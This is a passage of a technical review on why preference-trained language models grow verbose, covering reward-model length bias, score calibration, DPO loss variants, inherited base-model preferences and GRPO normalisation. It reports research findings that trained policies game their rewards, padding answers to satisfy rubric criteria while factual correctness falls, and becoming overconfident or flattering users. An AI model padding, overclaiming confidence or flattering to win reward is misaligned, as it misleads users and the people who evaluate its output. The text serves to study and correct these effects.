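Some newer reward models have the opposite fault, at least in arithmetic. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, where a solution's correctness doesn't depend on its length. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or expanded.

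The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The number after each arrow is from a version of the model with its "length direction" removed, as explained below.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
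| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The older DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when they were about equally long. When the correct solution was verbose, it reached 84% accuracy by picking the longer text. The four newer models were much better at recognising correct solutions, but their accuracy fell by between 7 and 25 percentage points when the correct solution was verbose.

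Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers. The researchers didn't test this explanation by training a model without the curation. Each verbose solution is also a single rewrite by a fairly small model, so mistakes or clumsy phrasing it introduced could explain part of the drop.

These models don't penalise length everywhere. All three Skywork models gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same open-ended AlpacaEval request, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.13. In experiments by Li and colleagues, answers doubled in length with Skywork Llama 8B as the reward model, although a developer who had tested it only on arithmetic would have expected them to get shorter.

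Removing the length direction works on the reward model's internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes from an answer before its last layer turns them into a score. The researchers averaged these representations over the verbose solutions and over the concise ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction $p$. They then subtracted from each representation $h$ the part that lies along it:

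$$h' = h - (p^{\top} h)\,p$$

The last layer calculates the score from $h'$, with no retraining needed. For the AllenAI model, this cut the gap between concise and verbose solutions from 25 points to about 6. DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose solutions fell to 47%, so its earlier success had come almost entirely from length. The small improvement in Skywork Llama 8B could be due to chance.

In most of the models, a single direction in the representations captured most of the information about length. A simple classifier using the AllenAI model's representations separated verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly, but it did no better than guessing after the researchers removed that direction. Some of the information remained in the smallest Skywork model, so that model seems to encode length in more than one way.

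The correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. It also had little practical benefit for the newer models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to a maths problem, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The 64 solutions probably differed less in length than the specially expanded ones.

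### Adjusting scores after training

Post-hoc calibration leaves the reward model alone and adjusts only its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real merit $r^*$ and a bonus $b$ that depends only on its length $\ell$:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b\big(\ell(y)\big)$$

Researchers collect the reward model's scores for many answers, fit a smooth curve to estimate the average score at each length, and subtract from each answer's score the average for its length. Suppose a 2,000-character answer scores 1.5 and an 800-character answer scores 1.0. If answers of those lengths average 1.2 and 0.4, the adjusted scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

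The adjustment assumes that quality is unrelated to length on average. If longer answers really are better, it also removes some of the reward they deserve. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a setting that subtracts only part of the length bonus.

Across 33 reward models, calibration raised the average RewardBench score by 3.1 points, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.0 to a gain of 9.2. Subtracting a fixed amount per character raised the average by 2.2 points. The average correlation between length and score, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.29 to 0.02.

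The researchers also built preference pairs from the calibrated scores, so their study tests the preference data too. They took five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, marked the highest-scoring as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and ran DPO on the pairs. The table shows results with one of the two reward models they tried, with lengths in characters.

| Starting model | Scores used to build the pairs | Mean answer length | Length-controlled win rate |
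|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None (before DPO) | 1,967 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 2,404 | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Calibrated | 1,867 | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None (before DPO) | 1,521 | 47.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 2,365 | 62.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Calibrated | 1,798 | 69.5% |

For each starting model, the two DPO runs used the same prompts, candidate answers and algorithm. They differed only in which answers the scores selected as chosen and rejected, and the calibrated scores led to answers 22% to 24% shorter than the original scores did. This is some of the cleanest evidence that preference pairs affect verbosity. But Gemma's answers still grew by 18% with calibrated scores, about a third of their growth with the original ones. Either the better candidate answers were somewhat longer, or something besides the reward model's length bias also lengthened Gemma's answers.

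Fein and colleagues, who propose a competing method, found a weakness in calibration. Its curve comes from answers to all prompts together, while a policy learns which answers to the same prompt score higher. If prompts that call for long answers happen to receive high scores for every answer, the curve slopes upwards even when length makes no difference within any prompt. Subtracting the curve then penalises the longer answers to each prompt.

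Calibration had a similar effect on AlpacaEval answers. The average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. All three Skywork models switched from slightly favouring longer answers to slightly favouring shorter ones. On maths problems, calibration made all four newer models favour longer solutions, and the AllenAI model's accuracy in picking the best of 64 solutions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

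### When a length penalty shifts the problem elsewhere

A correction can also shorten answers but make them worse. In the GRPO experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the length penalty shortened answers but lowered accuracy on TriviaQA's open questions by 15 points and made the policy overconfident. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Confidence also became less predictive of correctness, as the chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random incorrect one fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

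When a length penalty removes the reward for longer answers, training pushes harder on other features that the reward model favours, an effect called reward bias substitution. Confidence is likely to be one of these features. Fein and colleagues found that reward models were on average 22.6 points less likely to prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Hedging already lowers the policy's reward, and lowers it more under a length penalty.

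Overconfidence probably doesn't explain the whole loss of accuracy, since confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15. Shorter answers may have left the model less room to reason its way to a correct answer. The penalty also wasn't adjusted for the reward model's length bias, which was weak on general requests. A penalty matched to that bias might do less damage.

Pressure for brevity might also encourage models to flatter users by agreeing with them. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts about personal disputes in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the GRPO experiment, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on flattery.

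They also reviewed 30 published studies of ways to reduce biases in preference training. In five, real quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared when the researchers retested the methods. Another 12 reported better answers from the trained policy but didn't track a stated set of other superficial features, and the other 13 didn't measure whether the policy's answers improved. None could rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another. Many of the methods may work as intended, but the evidence is incomplete.

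### Why a fixed test set can't certify a correction

Most tests of reward models use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that such a test can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because a policy writes its own answers, and features that are unrelated in the test set may be correlated in those answers.

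Their proof imagines a reward model that adds up three features with equal weight: length, another superficial feature and real quality. The correction removes length from the sum. Training then gives a different policy than it would have without the correction, and the average of feature $j$ differs by:

$$\Delta_j = -\,\frac{\Sigma_{1j}}{\beta}$$

Here $\Sigma_{1j}$ is the correlation between length and feature $j$ in the starting model's answers, and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. When training stops rewarding length, it also stops rewarding features that correlate positively with length. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the correction lowers quality by one standard deviation when length and quality have a correlation of 0.5, and raises it by the same amount when the correlation is −0.5.

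The proof compares four starting models:

| Correlation of length with the other superficial feature | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Quality rises and the other feature stays the same |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Quality rises, but the other feature shifts |
| 0.5 | Slightly above 0 | Quality falls slightly and the other feature shifts |
| 0 | 0.5 | Quality falls and the other feature stays the same |

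The four cases differ only in the starting model. They use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so any score computed on the test set is the same in all four.

The researchers classify the third case as bias substitution even though the other feature decreases, because their definition covers any shift in another superficial feature. For confidence to rise, as it did in the GRPO experiment, longer answers would have to be less confident, which is plausible because hedging adds words.

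The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting model. If they do, and $\beta$ is known, a tester can weight each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the policy's own answers. The developer uses the reward model with and without the correction, either in a short training run or to pick the best of many answers, and compares the results for quality, length, confidence and flattery. The test should be repeated with at least two starting models from different families. They proved that such a comparison can distinguish the four outcomes, but only for the features that the developer measures. It also requires a trustworthy measure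 of quality, which for open-ended answers usually comes from people or AI judges, who may themselves be biased towards longer answers.

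## Causes outside the preference data: the training objective, the base model and other rewards

In the dialogue data that Park and colleagues used, chosen replies were only about 5% longer than rejected ones, yet DPO policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Such a small difference can't explain the increase unless something in training magnifies it. Answers also get longer in training that uses no preference pairs, so preference data can't be the only cause of verbosity.

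### How training magnifies a small skew

In the earlier calculation, where labellers chose the longer answer 60% of the time, the best policy at a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$ raised that answer's odds about 58-fold.

The effect on average length follows from the same formula. Suppose the reward rises by a constant $k$ per token, and the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a normal distribution with mean $\bar\ell$ and standard deviation $s$. Multiplying a normal distribution by an exponential factor moves its mean but leaves its spread unchanged, so the new average length is:

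$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\ell] = \bar\ell + \frac{k\,s^2}{\beta}$$

If the longer answers in the earlier calculation have 100 extra tokens, their reward advantage of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41, gives a $k$ of about 0.0041. If the reference model's answers average 100 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, the average roughly doubles to 201 tokens at $\beta = 0.1$, but rises only to 120 at $\beta = 0.5$. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a mild preference can double the length of answers.

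The increase in length also depends on how much the reference model's answers vary in length, because training can only favour long answers that the model sometimes writes. This may be one reason DPO lengthened dialogue replies much more than summaries in the Pythia experiments. In the training data, the lengths of chosen replies had a standard deviation of 74 tokens, compared with 14 for summaries.

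The scale of the reward matters as much as $\beta$. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce policies whose answers differ in length.

This mechanism adds to the data explanation, because the training settings determine how far the policy shifts in response to a score difference that comes from the preference data. If the longer answer wins exactly half the time and the reward model learns nothing else about length, that difference is zero, and no value of $\beta$ changes the odds.

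Length also grows with PPO. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on the TL;DR summary comparisons, where preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. They ran PPO with the average score of five reward models, and the policy's summaries doubled in length. The amount of text copied from the original post also doubled, although the preference data favoured copying only slightly.

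A second result is harder to explain by amplification. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies contained a list. After PPO, the share was roughly 50% for the policy trained with the average of five reward models, and for three of the five policies trained with a single reward model. The data had no overall skew towards lists for the formula to amplify. The reward models may have associated lists with some other quality that labellers liked, or scored them higher only for certain prompts. Either way, a feature that looks neutral in an audit of the dataset can still change greatly in the policy's answers.

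Averaging several reward models didn't prevent these changes because all of them rewarded the same features. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging removes errors that differ between reward models, but that if the models share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased average rewards.

### The implicit reward on the policy's own answers

DPO has no separate reward model, so Park and colleagues examined its implicit reward to find out why answers grew longer. In Pythia 2.8B trained with DPO, this reward was barely related to length among answers from the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance among answers the policy had written itself.

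Park and colleagues concluded that the growth in length comes from extrapolation. The policy writes answers much longer than those it trained on, and for these answers the implicit reward rises with length, though it does so only slightly on the training data. This would explain how a dataset with almost no length skew could produce long answers.

However, part of the correlation is probably arithmetic. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

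$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

When the policy writes the answer, it tends to pick tokens that training has made more probable, so the log ratio per token is positive on average. Suppose that average is 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A 100-token answer then has an implicit reward of about 0.5 and a 200-token answer about 1.0, whatever the model has learned about length. This applies only to the policy's own answers, so it predicts the contrast Park and colleagues found. It would also explain why the correlation was strong even in policies trained with a length penalty, whose answers were much shorter.

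The doubling in length is therefore better evidence of amplification than the correlation is. A cleaner test of the implicit reward would compare its scores for padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, as researchers have done with separate reward models.

A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), repeated this regression with models of several sizes. Length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models and, at every size, in models that training kept closer to the reference model. The proposed explanation is that a model with little capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features. The second finding is consistent with the longer answers at low values of $\beta$, because length can account for a larger share of the change in a tightly constrained policy even though that policy changes less overall.

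### Subtracting length inside the DPO loss

Park and colleagues also changed the loss while keeping the preference pairs the same. They started from the reinforcement learning objective behind DPO and subtracted a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward. The best policy is then:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

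Solving for the reward gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

As in ordinary DPO, the term in $Z(x)$ cancels. The length term remains, and the loss becomes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The new term changes how strongly each pair affects the model. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the labeller's choice. A pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. The method resembles length balancing, except that it reweights pairs instead of deleting them.

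The penalty kept answers much closer in length to the SFT model's. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates against the chosen answers in the data rose slightly for dialogue and fell slightly for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Some policies trained with the penalty and a low $\beta$ wrote answers about as long as those of ordinary DPO at $\beta = 0.5$, but their win rates were nearly 20% better for dialogue and nearly 15% better for summaries. These policies had also moved further from the reference model, so their answers weren't shorter simply because the policies had changed less.

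Two runs on the dialogue data show when answers grow longer. Within the first tenth of an epoch, ordinary DPO made answers almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate peaked. Further training only increased length and KL divergence. With the penalty, length hardly rose at first, and the win rate improved steadily over two epochs. The final policy trained with the penalty had a higher win rate than the ordinary one, with answers just over half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

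Park and colleagues suggest that a model trained with ordinary DPO learns the length preference first and then fails to learn subtler features. The results fit this, and they show that a model can learn from these pairs without writing much longer answers. They don't show that the DPO loss caused the growth in length, because a length penalty would shorten answers regardless of what made them long.

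### Is the DPO loss itself sensitive to length?

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, put more of the blame on the loss. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it shrinks rapidly as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 100-token answer has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ and a 200-token answer about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. They then compared how strongly the loss responds to the probability of each answer in a pair:

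$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

This ratio is usually very large when the chosen answer is longer. Liu and colleagues infer that DPO then mainly raises the chosen answer's probability. When the rejected answer is longer, they infer that DPO mainly lowers that answer's probability, which needn't make the short one more likely. On this account, the model learns to write at length from long chosen answers without learning to be brief from long rejected ones.

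The derivatives are correct, but they exaggerate the imbalance. Training adjusts the model's parameters, and a given change in the parameters alters a tiny probability by a tiny amount. The two effects cancel, which leaves this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_l) - s_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

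DPO gives the chosen and rejected answers in a pair the same weight, whatever their lengths. Length can still matter, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms and often has a larger effect on the parameters. If making an answer less probable doesn't teach the model to write a shorter one, answers could grow even when the pairs have no length skew. Running DPO on length-balanced pairs would be the most direct test of this.

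To reduce the effect, Liu and colleagues propose LD-DPO, which gives less weight to the tokens in the longer answer that go past the length of the shorter one. If the answers have 200 and 300 tokens, the first 200 tokens of each count fully, and the log probabilities of the last 100 in the longer answer are multiplied by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. (This is a different $\alpha$ from the length penalty above.) Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the extra tokens from the calculation.

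An ablation with Llama 3 8B Instruct gives some support to Liu and colleagues' account. With ordinary DPO, the model's answers to AlpacaEval's requests averaged 393 tokens. Discounting only the excess tokens of chosen answers reduced this to 352, discounting only those of rejected answers reduced it to 351, and doing both reduced it to 308. The drop to 351 is surprising if length skew is the only cause, because pairs with a long rejected answer should push the model towards brevity, and weakening them should have made its answers longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the discount redirects training towards the shorter chosen answer. This is evidence that the form of the loss matters, although it comes from a single model.

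### Changing the loss but not the pairs

Other researchers have removed the sum over tokens in different ways. SimPO (simple preference optimization) scores an answer by its average log probability per token, without a reference model. SamPO, the method in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, uses equal numbers of tokens from both answers. For answers of 200 and 300 tokens, it uses all of the shorter answer and a random 200 tokens from the longer one. The same paper also tested averaging over tokens, multiplying the rewards by the mean length of the two answers to correct for their different scale. Sampling and averaging removed the dependence on length about equally well.

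Liu and colleagues compared these methods on the same UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives average answer length in tokens on AlpacaEval, with the length-controlled win rate in brackets. R-DPO is Park and colleagues' length penalty. Training started from a model with only supervised fine-tuning in the first column, and from chat models that had already been through their developers' own training in the others.

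| Training | Llama 3 8B, SFT only | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 2 13B Chat | Qwen2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 167 (8.4%) | 326 (38.3%) | 452 (23.5%) | 373 (34.1%) |
| DPO | 235 (12.6%) | 393 (40.2%) | 487 (25.5%) | 437 (35.6%) |
| SimPO | 194 (10.0%) | 374 (39.1%) | 471 (26.4%) | 430 (35.1%) |
| SamPO | 200 (14.6%) | 368 (40.8%) | 484 (26.1%) | 399 (37.1%) |
| R-DPO | 155 (12.2%) | 318 (41.1%) | 461 (26.3%) | 365 (38.9%) |
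| LD-DPO | 144 (16.8%) | 308 (44.0%) | 449 (28.2%) | 356 (40.9%) |

DPO lengthened the answers of all four models by 8% to 41%. SimPO and SamPO reduced this growth in every case, by between about a tenth and about three fifths, but answers were still longer than the starting model's. If DPO's sum over tokens were the only cause, these methods should have removed nearly all of the growth. The remaining growth could reflect the length skew in the preference pairs, or features such as detail and formatting that tend to come with length.

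R-DPO and LD-DPO brought answers back to about the starting length or below it, and in most cases had better length-controlled win rates than DPO. Both methods have a setting that lets researchers control how much answers shrink. A different loss can therefore compensate for the preference pairs' effect on length, but these results don't establish how much of the original growth came from the pairs and how much from DPO's loss.

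Results with LD-DPO also suggest that some of the extra text in longer answers is worth learning from. Llama 3 8B Instruct performed best at $\alpha = 0.5$ and worse at $\alpha = 0$, where the model learns nothing from that extra text.

The effect of DPO on length also varies between experiments. The SamPO paper found that DPO on UltraFeedback left the answer length of Llama 3 8B Instruct unchanged, whereas here it rose by 21%. The two papers also recorded different lengths for the starting model, so differences in setup can evidently matter as much as the choice of loss. The effect also depends on the test questions, since DPO made Qwen2 7B Instruct's answers longer on AlpacaEval but shorter on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories.

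Correcting the loss can't fully repair badly constructed pairs. Curci and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's implicit reward by its length, and trained a small OLMo 2 model on two datasets. Training on the original pairs, with answers from many models, raised its average benchmark score by 4.8 points. Training on pairs that always took the chosen answer from one model and the rejected answer from another lowered it by 0.1 points. These scores don't measure verbosity, but they show that a model trained with a length-normalised loss can still learn other superficial differences between the two sources.

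### Preferences inherited from the base model

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it may favour some kinds of text before it is trained on any preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such preferences by having ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love".

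To rule out differences in the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same pairs and settings. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the beginning, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped closing. When the researchers varied the amount of data, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. Even then, a gap remained between these models and a third family, Qwen. The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models, so it predates preference training.

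The study tested values, not length, and its test, which scored single words, can't detect a preference for longer answers. But the same process could plausibly apply to length. That would help explain why the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured longer answers when their training labels apparently didn't. Researchers could check this by training reward models from several base models on the same length-balanced pairs, then comparing their scores for long and short versions of the same answers.

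Eisenstein and colleagues provide some evidence that a reward model's judgments depend on the pretrained model it starts from. They pretrained five copies of a T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which affects the initial parameters and the sample of training text. Reward models built from these copies were about equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when two of them with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

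Length was an exception to this disagreement, since summaries grew substantially with each of the five reward models. The cause therefore can't be an accident of one pretraining run. It could be the shared preference data or something common to all T5 models, because the five copies had the same design and drew on the same collection of text.

The strength of the starting model may also affect how much it relies on length. Liu and colleagues found that LD-DPO worked best with a stronger discount for Llama 2 13B Chat than for the more capable Llama 3 8B Instruct. The follow-up to Park and colleagues' work also found that weaker models relied more on length. Each study trained the models it compared on the same data, so the base model seems to change how strongly a model responds to the pairs. A model could also inherit a length bias that the pairs don't contain, but nobody has yet demonstrated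 this for length.

### Rewards for covering a checklist

Many developers now train models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model called a verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that these criteria carry:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. With ten equally weighted criteria, an answer that adds three paragraphs to meet one more of them gains 0.1. The extra paragraphs don't lower the score unless they break another criterion.

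In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, answers became 4.1 times as long on medical questions and 2.4 times as long on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate verifier, they became 2.8 and 1.6 times as long.

The researchers classified nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was on including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on avoiding errors or other unwanted content. During training with the more accurate verifier, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell slightly. When the researchers followed the same prompts through training, answers that met more inclusion criteria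 also tended to be longer, with a correlation of 0.53, but avoidance criteria showed no such relationship.

Much of the added text made the answers worse. Language models judged the answers, and when given the medical rubrics they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judges might have penalised length too heavily, but the fall in factual correctness suggests that the problem went beyond style.

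This training used no preference pairs, so a length skew in such pairs can't have directly caused the growth. In models trained this way, the likely source is the rubric. The evidence for this is correlational, and the researchers suggest reweighting the criteria as a next step. The training algorithm may also have contributed, but it was the same with both verifiers, so the difference in growth between them probably comes from the reward.

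A different reward can shorten answers. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained a summarisation model to write only statements that the source document supports, using a reward model trained on labels for logical consistency instead of preferences. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because each extra detail is another chance to make a mistake.

### Rewards for correct answers

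Developers train reasoning models largely with verifiable rewards, which depend on whether a final answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Answers often get much longer during this training. Some of the growth may be useful, since working through more steps can help a model solve harder problems, but some may come from how GRPO averages over tokens.

GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage $A_i$, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Leaving out the limits on the size of each update, the objective is:

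$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{mean}_i\,(A_i\,\bar\rho_i)\big], \qquad \bar\rho_i = \frac{\rho_{i,1} + \rho_{i,2} + \dots + \rho_{i,|y_i|}}{|y_i|}$$

Here $\mathrm{mean}_i$ is the average over the group, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio of token $t$'s current probability to its probability when the model wrote answer $i$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies the division by $|y_i|$ as a source of length bias. Suppose two wrong answers, one with 200 tokens and the other with 2,000, each have an advantage of −1. Each token in the short answer gets a penalty of 0.005, while each token in the long one gets 0.0005. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it favors short ones because they get more reward per token.

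The paper suggests that this may partly explain why the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, kept getting longer throughout training. In a related experiment with a simpler training method, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small Qwen3 model trained with GRPO wrote longer wrong answers than right ones. This matches the argument's prediction, but harder problems could also produce answers that are longer and more often wrong.

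Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), it is minor in GRPO because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance. It is larger in a related algorithm, group sequence policy optimization, where correct answers dominate the updates and outputs tend to get shorter. The effect should also favour longer answers when the model often fails and shorter ones when it often succeeds. One remedy, used in DAPO, is to divide the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has the same weight.

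This cause is independent of preference data, but it mainly affects the length of reasoning, which users may not see. A model could reason at length and still give a short final answer. Whether long reasoning also makes ordinary replies wordier is a separate question.

The same normalisation could also add to length growth when the reward comes from preference data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found it in many open-source versions of PPO, and an answer that a reward model scores below average is penalised in the same way as a wrong one. However, it was probably not the main cause of length growth in the GRPO experiment by Li and colleagues, where reducing the reward for long answers removed nearly all of the growth for the 8-billion-parameter model.
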